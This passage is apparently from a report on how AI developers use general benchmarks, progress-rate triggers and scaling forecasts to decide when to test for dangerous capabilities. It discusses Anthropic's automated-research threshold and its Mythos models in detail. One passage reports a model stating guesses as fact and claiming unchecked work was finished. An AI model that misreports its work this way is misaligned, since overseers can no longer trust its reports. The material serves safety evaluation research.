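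The Forum's other advice is sounder. It suggests choosing benchmarks that correlate strongly with ability in many fields, and asking questions in several ways so that a score doesn't depend on the wording. Developers can begin with a small part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the result is close to a level of concern. If a model is far below that level, a modest gain needs no further testing even if the measurement is quite wrong, but a small gain may matter when the model is close to it.

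Tasks that give partial credit can provide earlier warning, because under pass-or-fail marking a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step task scores zero, the same as a model that completes none.

### How closely general and dangerous abilities are related

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

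A correlation of about 0.7 is rather low for a safety screen. Suppose both general and dangerous ability follow a bell curve across a company's models, and the top tenth in dangerous ability count as dangerous. If the company flags the 27 percent of models with the highest general scores, as in the first example, it catches about 79 percent of the dangerous ones. With a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only 61 percent. Catching 90 percent, as the example assumed, would require a correlation of about 0.82.

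The correlation among a company's current models may well be lower than 0.7. Epoch AI warns that its figures come from few models and that a wide range of release dates inflates them. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, but that is little help in ranking two models from the same year. The study also doesn't directly measure the correlation with weapons or cyberattack capabilities, because its categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other".

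Other evidence suggests a stronger link. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related. Noise in individual scores can hide part of a relationship, so an average of several benchmarks should be a better screen than a single benchmark.

Some real differences between models remain after averaging. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one large factor explains much of the variation in scores, with signs of a smaller second factor that is statistically borderline. Models high on the second factor tend to be good at agentic tasks, in which they act with tools over many steps, and weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. If the factor is real, a general screen could underestimate these models' ability to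 carry out cyberattacks, since that is an agentic task.

*FUSE* (2026) sorted chemistry and biology questions by how specific they were to a hazard and found that general scientific proficiency overstates a model's operational knowledge of hazards. Accuracy on one narrower set of 138 questions was up to 16.8 points lower than on the full set. A general benchmark can therefore exaggerate the danger, but this mainly causes false alarms, which a direct test can correct.

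General scores barely predict what a model tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' safety in agentic tests with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. This doesn't weaken the case for using general scores to screen for weapons ability, which concerns what a model can do. It matters more for loss of control, which Microsoft added to its list of dangers in 2026, because that danger depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

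### Claude Mythos Preview on general and cyber benchmarks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released it only to selected partners for defensive security work. The model became a test of whether cyber ability can advance much faster than general ability.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, on the same scale as its general index, which summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's mathematics and software engineering indices reuse benchmarks from the general index, but the cyber index adds many that are not in it. On the cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

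Mythos Preview was much closer to the trend on general ability than on cyber ability. In May, *How good is Mythos?* used public scores to estimate that the model was about 1 month ahead on Epoch's general index, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A different choice of benchmarks gave 2 months. If the central estimates for cyber and general ability are both right, the model was 5 or 6 months further ahead on cyber.

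The same May analysis, however, also put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead on cyber tests. Its strongest evidence was CyberGym, on which the model scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was already essentially saturated, so it could not show a large difference. By June, Epoch could include two harder benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, on which Mythos Preview had made big gains. Some earlier comparisons had also used an internal snapshot much weaker than the version released to partners. The June estimate is more convincing for both reasons, but it also means the direct cyber tests available in May were a poor guide to the model's cyber ability.

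On Anthropic's own version of the general index, Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of earlier Anthropic models, which would mean that general ability had risen along with cyber ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, and that the company may optimise more heavily for its own tests. Comparing a model only with its predecessors from the same company can also make catching up look like a leap. The evidence for a large gap between general and cyber ability is therefore suggestive, and it comes from one model.

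Any reasonable screen would have flagged Mythos Preview anyway, because its general scores were among the highest of any model. But a screen could miss a weaker model with the same imbalance. If a model's general ability is six months behind the frontier and its cyber ability is six months ahead of its general ability, its cyber ability matches the frontier. A developer that skips direct cyber tests for every model whose general ability is six months behind would not detect this.

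Even the cyber index covers only part of the danger, because it mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview was for the same money.

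### Narrow models

A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help design a pathogen even if it could not answer any questions in a reasoning test. A general screen would give it a very low score or none at all. Epoch AI similarly warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field.

The Frontier Model Forum says developers may exempt models below a certain amount of training compute from full tests, but not models with specialised capabilities, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences. Under METR's template, the stricter rules apply to any model with special training on chemical or biological data, whatever it scores. A developer can apply this rule before training starts, since it already knows what data it plans to use. METR adds that biological design tools may need further tests and safeguards that the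 template doesn't cover.

Microsoft's framework has no such exception. The laws that define its scope rely heavily on training compute, so a small biological model could fall outside them. Its fine-tuning rule may not help either. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, far below Microsoft's limit of a third. A company could therefore give a general model specialist biological training without triggering a new screen. Microsoft repeats the screen every six months, but general benchmarks might not detect the change. It also repeats the deeper assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability, but only for models that have already had one.

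General benchmarks can also miss risks that come from new inputs and tools. The Forum gives the example of a new type of input or output that makes a model more useful for hands-on laboratory work. It says such a model may deserve thorough testing even if its general scores are below the frontier.

### More direct screens

Microsoft currently considers general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator, but intends to replace them with more direct tests of weapons development, cyberattacks and the other dangers it tracks as those tests improve. Other companies already use direct tests that take few resources to run. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) compares a new model with two that Amazon had already assessed, using benchmarks of hazardous knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The Lite model scored consistently higher than the earlier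 models on tests that emphasise procedures, but a company that screened models by size or product tier could have skipped testing it.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a specialised coding model, which the company still tested on chemistry and biology. The model scored at or below the level of similar open models, including Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. This is good evidence that releasing it would add little to what people could already download, but weaker evidence that it is safe, because that conclusion depends on how thoroughly the other models were tested.

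Cheap direct tests also become saturated. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Under Microsoft's 70 percent rule, those tasks would already be close to retirement. A general benchmark may also catch a broad jump in ability that direct tests miss because nobody thought to test for it.

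A developer can use both screens and flag a model that scores highly on either. Suppose each screen catches 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 80 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would catch 99 percent of dangerous models, and the company with 20 models would directly test about 8.5 of them, instead of 5.4 with one screen. The errors won't be fully independent, since a badly prompted model may do poorly on both. But a biology test and a reasoning test are much less likely to miss the same model than two runs of the same reasoning test.

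## Triggers based on the rate of progress

Developers use general benchmarks mainly to judge how capable a model is, but they can also use them to track how quickly models are improving and treat a sudden acceleration as a trigger. This trigger is meant to catch AI that speeds up AI research, a danger that tests of a single model measure poorly. If each model helps build a better one, which then helps even more, capabilities could grow faster than the developer can prepare safeguards.

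Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as crossing a capability threshold, if automation plausibly caused the doubling. Since April 2026, the company has measured the rate with an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks.

### How many benchmarks become one score

To measure a rate of progress, a developer needs scores that are comparable over several years. No single benchmark can provide them, because models soon reach its maximum score, and averages are misleading when models have taken different tests. Exam boards also have to compare pupils who sat different papers. One solution is item response theory, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together.

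Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula that the organisation uses for an index of mathematics questions:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50 percent. The constant a, called discrimination, sets how sharply P changes as ability moves above or below difficulty. A computer finds the values that best match the results of many models on many questions.

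If a is 1 throughout, a model that scores 73 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. So does a model that scores 27 percent on a harder benchmark of difficulty 2, because σ(−1) is 0.27. The two models are about equally able, even though they have no benchmark in common. This comparison works only if enough other models have scores on both benchmarks to show how much harder the second one is.

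The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the general index from the previous section, applies this theory to whole benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, but this doesn't affect comparisons between two rates of progress. Those comparisons require a point to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which is only an assumption of the formula.

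The estimates are least reliable when a model is close to the maximum score. When a is 1, a rise from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.04 to the estimated ability, while a rise from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.70. A few badly worded questions can therefore change the best models' estimates substantially, and those estimates are the ones needed to tell whether progress has accelerated.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the company's own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Most of these benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Outsiders can't recalculate the score because they don't have the internal results.

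### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

Under the policy, the second case applies only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

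Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year, with compute and algorithmic efficiency each contributing a factor of three. Doubling that rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year. In its policy, Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

This standard is hard to meet if AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not data centre construction. If compute still grows threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold for the combined growth to reach 81-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. AI could make algorithmic progress two and a half times as fast without crossing the threshold. Anthropic says it intends the trigger to go off early in a feedback loop, but the loop could already be quite strong by then.

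Anthropic recommends that any company that crosses the threshold be able to argue that even a leading state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. Even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, should not be able to misuse the models in that way. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards. That would help because both the security work and the measurement take a long time.

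### A slope ratio from four invented models

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' AECI scores against time and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled. The company counts only models that advance the frontier and uses the best-scoring configuration of each.

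Suppose a developer releases four models, at years 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, and they score 120, 130, 140 and 150. With the breakpoint at the third model, the early line rises by 10 points a year and the late line by 20, so the slope ratio is 2. With the breakpoint at the second model, the late line is fitted to three models, so its slope is only about 12.9 points a year and the ratio drops to 1.29.

Half a year later, the developer releases a fifth model. The table shows how the ratio changes if progress continues at the old pace or at the new one.

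| Models included | Breakpoint at second model | Breakpoint at third model |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| Plus a fifth that scores 155 (old pace) | 1.29 | 1.5 |
| Plus a fifth that scores 160 (new pace) | 1.49 | 2.0 |

After four models, the developer can't tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration. It can start to tell them apart after the fifth model, but by then it has trained that model under the old safeguards.

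The ratio is also very sensitive to errors in the newest score and to the newest model's release date. If the fourth model's true score could be up to three points higher or lower, the ratio with the later breakpoint could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6. If that model had come out three months later with the same score, the ratio would be 1.33.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 2x line

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated the slope ratio with breakpoints at each of the three preceding models and got results between 1.86 and 4.3. The measured rate of progress therefore more than doubled for at least one breakpoint. The company acknowledged that its trajectory had bent upwards and that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

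Anthropic also refitted the whole index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This is a useful check against false alarms. It reported that the historical trend had been steady enough for a real departure to be detectable, although the trend contains only a handful of models.

The error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. They show how much a model's score depends on which of these benchmarks Anthropic includes, but they probably understate that uncertainty. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, the spread of scores across random 80 percent samples is only half the usual standard error, because any two samples share most of their benchmarks. AECI isn't a simple average, but its refits overlap in the same way.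 The error bars also don't account for types of ability that none of the benchmarks measure.

Anthropic presents AECI as a way to rule out acceleration driven by AI. The company reasons that AI can't have sped up progress if overall progress has not sped up, but that any speedup has to be explained. The slope ratio therefore needed investigating, and Anthropic ended up giving four reasons why the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI.

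### Anthropic's case that AI did not cause the bend

The most direct reason is that human researchers made the advances behind the model. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said that the weaker models available at the time had not helped significantly. If this is right, it explains the bend without automation. But the company says this is the evidence it is least able to support publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

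This evidence would be hard to judge even with full access. A researcher who had the crucial idea may easily discount the hours AI saved in writing code or running experiments. Anthropic also limits its claim to the gains it can identify, and has not published how much of the jump in AECI they explain. The policy's test is now whether it is *plausible* that automation accounts for a substantial part of a doubling, so to clear a model Anthropic has to show that this explanation is implausible. Interviews that outsiders cannot read give the public little evidence of that.

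Anthropic also points out that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. Any AI contribution to the bend would have come from the models that helped build Mythos Preview, not from Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic is right about this, but it is a weakness of the measure, not evidence that the model is below the threshold. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic *expects*, which can't yet appear in any model's score.

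A trigger based on the AECI slope alone would almost always be late. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the next frontier model came out on 9 June. If Mythos Preview had doubled the pace of research on its first day, AECI could not have reflected any of that speedup for about fifteen weeks, and even then only through a model developed partly without the extra help.

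Another reason is that higher productivity may not speed up progress by the same factor. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average (geometric mean), as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that because research also needs compute to test ideas at scale, this fourfold increase makes progress less than twice as fast. It estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift that staff reported.

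Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation, but a simple version would set the progress multiplier equal to the productivity gain raised to a power, called the elasticity. If it takes a 40-fold productivity gain to double the rate of progress, the elasticity is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the rate of progress and meet the first half of the threshold. The argument is sound in principle, but its conclusion depends on the elasticity, which outsiders can't check.

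The survey may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that METR, which tested a later model, suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity. An overestimate would support Anthropic's conclusion, but it would also make surveys less useful as an early warning.

Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and some apparent discoveries were competent work on an approach that a person had specified. The company admits that checking only positive claims introduces a selection bias. Nobody looked as hard for contributions that staff had missed, or added up the many small ones that could together speed up a research team.

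Anthropic based its decision on the threshold mainly on the experience of its own staff, rather than on any of these four. Staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would lower these numbers, as one had for the previous model, but did not hold one this time. The decision seems reasonable, but it came from informed judgement, and the main effect of the slope ratio was that the company had to explain its decision.

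### From Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5.2

Later models provided evidence that the first calculation lacked. Anthropic's frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the trend, which is less than a month ahead and within the normal error. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not count as a frontier model and did not change the slope ratio.

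Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts Mythos 5, the first new frontier model, about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that the trend had moved up without becoming steeper, and that this was inconsistent with a compounding acceleration. For this and later models, it relied on their distance from the old line and their place on the trend.

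The scores for the four most recent frontier-level models were:

| Model | System card | AECI at the time | 95% interval | Refitted in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 (calculated in June) | 156.2 to 162.8 | not given |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 162.0 |

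Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points over Mythos Preview in nine weeks, or about 13.8 points a year, which is almost exactly the old pace. At double that pace, it would have gained 4.7 points. The central estimates therefore support Anthropic's reading, but they can't rule out a doubling. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95 percent margin on the difference between them is about 5 points either way.

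With errors of that size, progress would have to run at double speed for four to five months before the extra gain between two models exceeded the margin. By then, the models would have improved as much as they previously did in about nine months. The true delay may be shorter, because scores based on shared benchmarks share some of their error, or longer, if the refits understate the uncertainty.

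The classification of Opus 5 shows a weakness in the rule for choosing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the model the highest AECI score the company had measured, but classes it as non-frontier because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. In September, Anthropic called the same model its previous frontier. Including Opus 5 from the start would probably have lowered the slope ratio, because it was less than a point ahead of Mythos 5 after more than six weeks. A company should decide how it will classify models before it sees their scores, even though the choice did not make Anthropic's results look better in this case.

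The September card also shows how much a score can change later. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, and the latest recalculation lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the old pace. On the new version, Mythos 5.1 gained 2.5 points over Mythos 5 in twelve weeks, or about 11 a year. Anthropic interprets the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time event, and after three more models that is the best explanation of the scores.

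In November Anthropic released another upgrade. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable answers, and thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about the automated research threshold. Outsiders will find this accusation hard to settle while much of the evidence on attribution remains private.

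### Other measures of acceleration

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours. The method is closely related to item response theory, except that human working time sets the difficulty of each task in advance. Progress is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the rate of progress halves the time the horizon takes to double.

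An outside organisation can produce this measure, and its unit is much easier to understand than an AECI point. But the measure relies mostly on software tasks, and METR needs tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. According to Anthropic, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with ordinary progress, but also with something faster.

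Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well each predicted the next six months. It found strong evidence of acceleration in every measure except the WeirdML index. The best description was one line for older models and another for reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast.

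This speed-up shows a weakness in any trigger based on pace alone. It coincided with more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and models that write out their reasoning. New training methods can explain it without AI automating much research, so a rule that reacted to a doubling alone would have given a false alarm. To prevent such false alarms, Anthropic requires that automation plausibly caused the increase.

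Such a speed-up also changes the baseline. Suppose progress ran at a rate of 1 before reasoning models and has run at 2.5 since, without significant help from AI. Because Anthropic compares against the fastest extended progress it has seen, its threshold would be twice that, or 5. A company that kept the older baseline would set the threshold at 2, and progress would already have passed it.

Epoch's fourth measure, the WeirdML index, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained models. There were also few early results to compare with. Epoch warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

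An overall index has the opposite problem, because it can hide an acceleration in the most important skills by averaging them with others. METR found that Mythos 5.1's result on a contest to train a small language model quickly was consistent with an above-trend increase in some skills relevant to AI research, while its AECI score was on trend. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for similar tasks, and it still rated Mythos 5.1 below experts in open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. A developer that wants early warning of automated research should therefore track AI research skills separately.

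### Measuring how much research AI does

Trends in capability measure the results of research, so they can't show whether people or AI did it. A company has to examine its own work to learn that. Anthropic combines estimates of staff productivity with data on how much staff use AI and how much of their output it helps produce. These measures can change within days of a new model's arrival. When staff began using Opus 5, the company did not see the jump in adoption that it would expect from a large practical advance in research ability.

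Anthropic publishes only part of this information, for competitive reasons. Its summaries have become slightly less reassuring over time. In June it judged AI's contribution to be "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and in July it changed this to "short". By August it saw early signs of potential acceleration. In September it still concluded that its measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI, but noted that they lag and might miss a very recent change.

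Anthropic has also developed a more concrete test, CoBench, for the other half of the threshold, the ability to replace researchers. A model receives Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at a past date, and has to find the cause of a technical problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent.

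The company has stated that level publicly, so outsiders can hold the company to a specific number. Mythos 5.1 fell short of it and scored slightly worse than Opus 5. CoBench can help show that a model is not ready to replace researchers, but a score above 85 percent would not prove that it is ready, since diagnosing a known problem is only part of research. Choosing which problems to study is harder to grade, and METR considers current models particularly weak at that kind of judgement.

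Examples from daily work cover some of what such a test leaves out. Anthropic reviewed 886 uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 and found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. A model that does this has to be supervised, which limits how much of a researcher's work it can take over. Supervised models could still speed up research a great deal, so this evidence is more relevant to whether models can replace researchers than to how much they can accelerate research.

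Outside review is the best remedy for the secrecy. In November METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, which drew on far more internal information than METR's tests of individual models. In reviews like this, outsiders can examine the interviews, usage data and redacted indicators without making them public. The reviews would be most useful on a fixed schedule, because waiting for AECI's slope to change would delay them by months.

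Internal measures are also necessary because a steady trend doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI. Anthropic believes that its use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. Suppose new ideas became harder to find, which halved the pace of human research, and AI assistance then doubled that pace. The slope ratio would stay at 1, so the company would see no acceleration in AECI, even though half of its progress would depend on AI.

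## Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

A forecast can trigger safeguards before training starts because it needs only the scores of earlier models and the plans for the next one, whereas a trigger that measures the pace of progress requires the developer to train and test new models first. To make the forecast, the developer fits a curve to past scores, extends it, and finds the compute or date at which the curve reaches the threshold.

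Such forecasts are often right to within a few points when they extrapolate only a short way and the test's scores change predictably. They are much less reliable when scores are still close to zero or when training methods change, which is when developers most want a warning.

### A forecast from two scores

Suppose a model scores 10 percent on a dangerous-capability test and its successor, trained with 4x the compute, scores 20 percent. The threshold is 50 percent. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so forecasters often assume an S-shaped logistic curve:

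ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · ln C

Here p is the score, C is compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is −2.20 at 10 percent, −1.39 at 20 percent and 0 at 50 percent. The first fourfold increase in compute raised it by 0.81, and it must rise another 1.39 to reach the 50 percent threshold. At that rate, this would take another 1.7 fourfold increases, or about 11x the second model's compute.

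If the slope b is half as steep, the crossing moves from about 11x to about 115x. The wait only roughly doubles, because developers increase compute exponentially. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, reaching 11x takes about 13 months and reaching 115x takes about 26.

Two scores leave the slope very uncertain. On a 100-question test, the standard error is 3 points for the first score and 4 for the second. True abilities of 12 and 17 percent are within those errors and would put the crossing at about 220x, or two and a half years away. True abilities of 8 and 23 percent fit just as well and would put it at about 4x, or seven months away.

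Scores of 10 and 20 percent also can't show where an S-shaped curve will level off. The calculation assumes that the highest possible score is 100 percent. If faulty questions lower that maximum to 60 percent, the same two results put the crossing at about 33x.

### From compute to a task score

Developers can get more data points by training a series of small models. They usually start by predicting the planned large model's loss from its compute, using the power law described earlier. They then use a second curve, often a logistic one, to convert that loss into a predicted score for the end of pre-training.

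Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested a method that skips the loss:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If this curve passes through the two scores in the example above, it reaches 50 percent at about 26x the compute instead of 11x.

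The team, based at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. It fitted each method to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct method was wrong by about 2 percent of the score on average, compared with 6 to 7 percent for the two-stage method, in which errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score. A separate breakdown by benchmark shows larger errors for the direct method, with an average of 4.7 percent across twelve benchmarks and 13 percent on one set of programming problems.

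Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores fluctuated, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or fell as models got better. Results also depended on details of the set-up. One test of common-sense questions showed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an erratic one in another's.

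The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method fixed and left out runs that scored within five points of chance, because those results were too noisy. A developer watching for a new dangerous capability can't leave out scores near chance, since it may have no others. Their curves also describe models that have only been pre-trained, so they don't include any gain from post-training.

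Better methods may narrow the gap. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that uses a model's loss on individual tokens instead of the average. The network predicted scores 44 percent better than logistic scaling laws across 66 tasks. But a review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), describes the record as mixed, because the difficulties of every training stage and evaluation behind a task score also affect forecasts of that score.

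A developer can also forecast within a single run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a small language model will form induction heads, internal circuits that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The forecast uses a precursor inside the model, gives a range of dates, and passed a blind test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance. It raised no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers deliberately blocked the ability from forming, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent. Induction heads are also much simpler than the capabilities that safety frameworks cover, and nobody knows what the precursor of weapons expertise would look like.

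### Fitting many public models at once

Outsiders rarely have the compute to train a series of models, but they can use other people's. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined about 100 public models from different families. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

S = θ · ln C + ν

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · S + k

S is general ability, which the method derives from standard benchmarks. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a given model family turns compute into ability, while w and k, which are the same for every family, convert ability into a score on the target task. Ruan reports that the method precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests that involve no tools or long tasks.

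One well-trained model is enough to cross a threshold, so the best performance matters more for safety than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute stay below. It fits S-shaped curves to the scores of thousands of open models from one period and checks them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent.

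This is a good result, but it is easy to overrate. A miss of 2 points can mean that twice as many models exceed the curve as should. Each check tested forecasts only about three months ahead, and only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered. A flat line, which doesn't account for compute, missed by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curves.

Hard mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, were exceptions. Between the start and end of the data, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3 percent to about 94 percent on the mathematics problems, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. New training methods had improved mathematical reasoning so much that an old curve predicting score from size was useless. Zhang and colleagues refit the curve when too many new models exceed it, which works for planning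 a budget but is too late for a safeguard. Planning a cyberattack is probably more like solving hard mathematics problems than recalling facts, so a forecast of cyber ability may go out of date just as quickly.

### Forecasting agents from release dates

An observational law needs results from a family of models before it can say anything about that family. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, looked for a method that needs less. They compared six. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from compute or from release date. The other four first predict general ability, which they measure either by the main factor behind several benchmark scores or by a rating from people's votes between pairs of answers. With release date t as the input, the two steps are

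z = c · t + d

score = σ(e · z + f)

where z is general ability, σ is the logistic function and the other letters are constants.

The team tested the methods on 38 models by repeatedly fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The most accurate method predicted the benchmark factor from the release date and then the score from that factor, with a typical error of 8 percentage points. Using the rating instead of the factor gave an error of about 10 points, and predicting the score directly from the date gave about 13. The least accurate method, which predicted the rating from compute and then the score from the rating, had an error of 20 points.

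If a score is rising by two points a month, an error of eight points moves the forecast crossing by four months. That is tolerable for some purposes, but some of the test windows lasted only two months and included very few frontier models. The team acknowledges that it has little evidence about longer forecasts.

Elicitation affected the forecasts more than the choice among the better methods did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software faults, with the team's simple scaffold and 62 percent with the best public one. Extrapolating from well-elicited results predicted a score of 90 percent around March 2026, while extrapolating from the simple scaffold predicted it in January 2028. A developer that elicits its models' abilities poorly could therefore predict a crossing almost two years too late, even if it uses the right curve to extrapolate.

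### Rare behaviour after release

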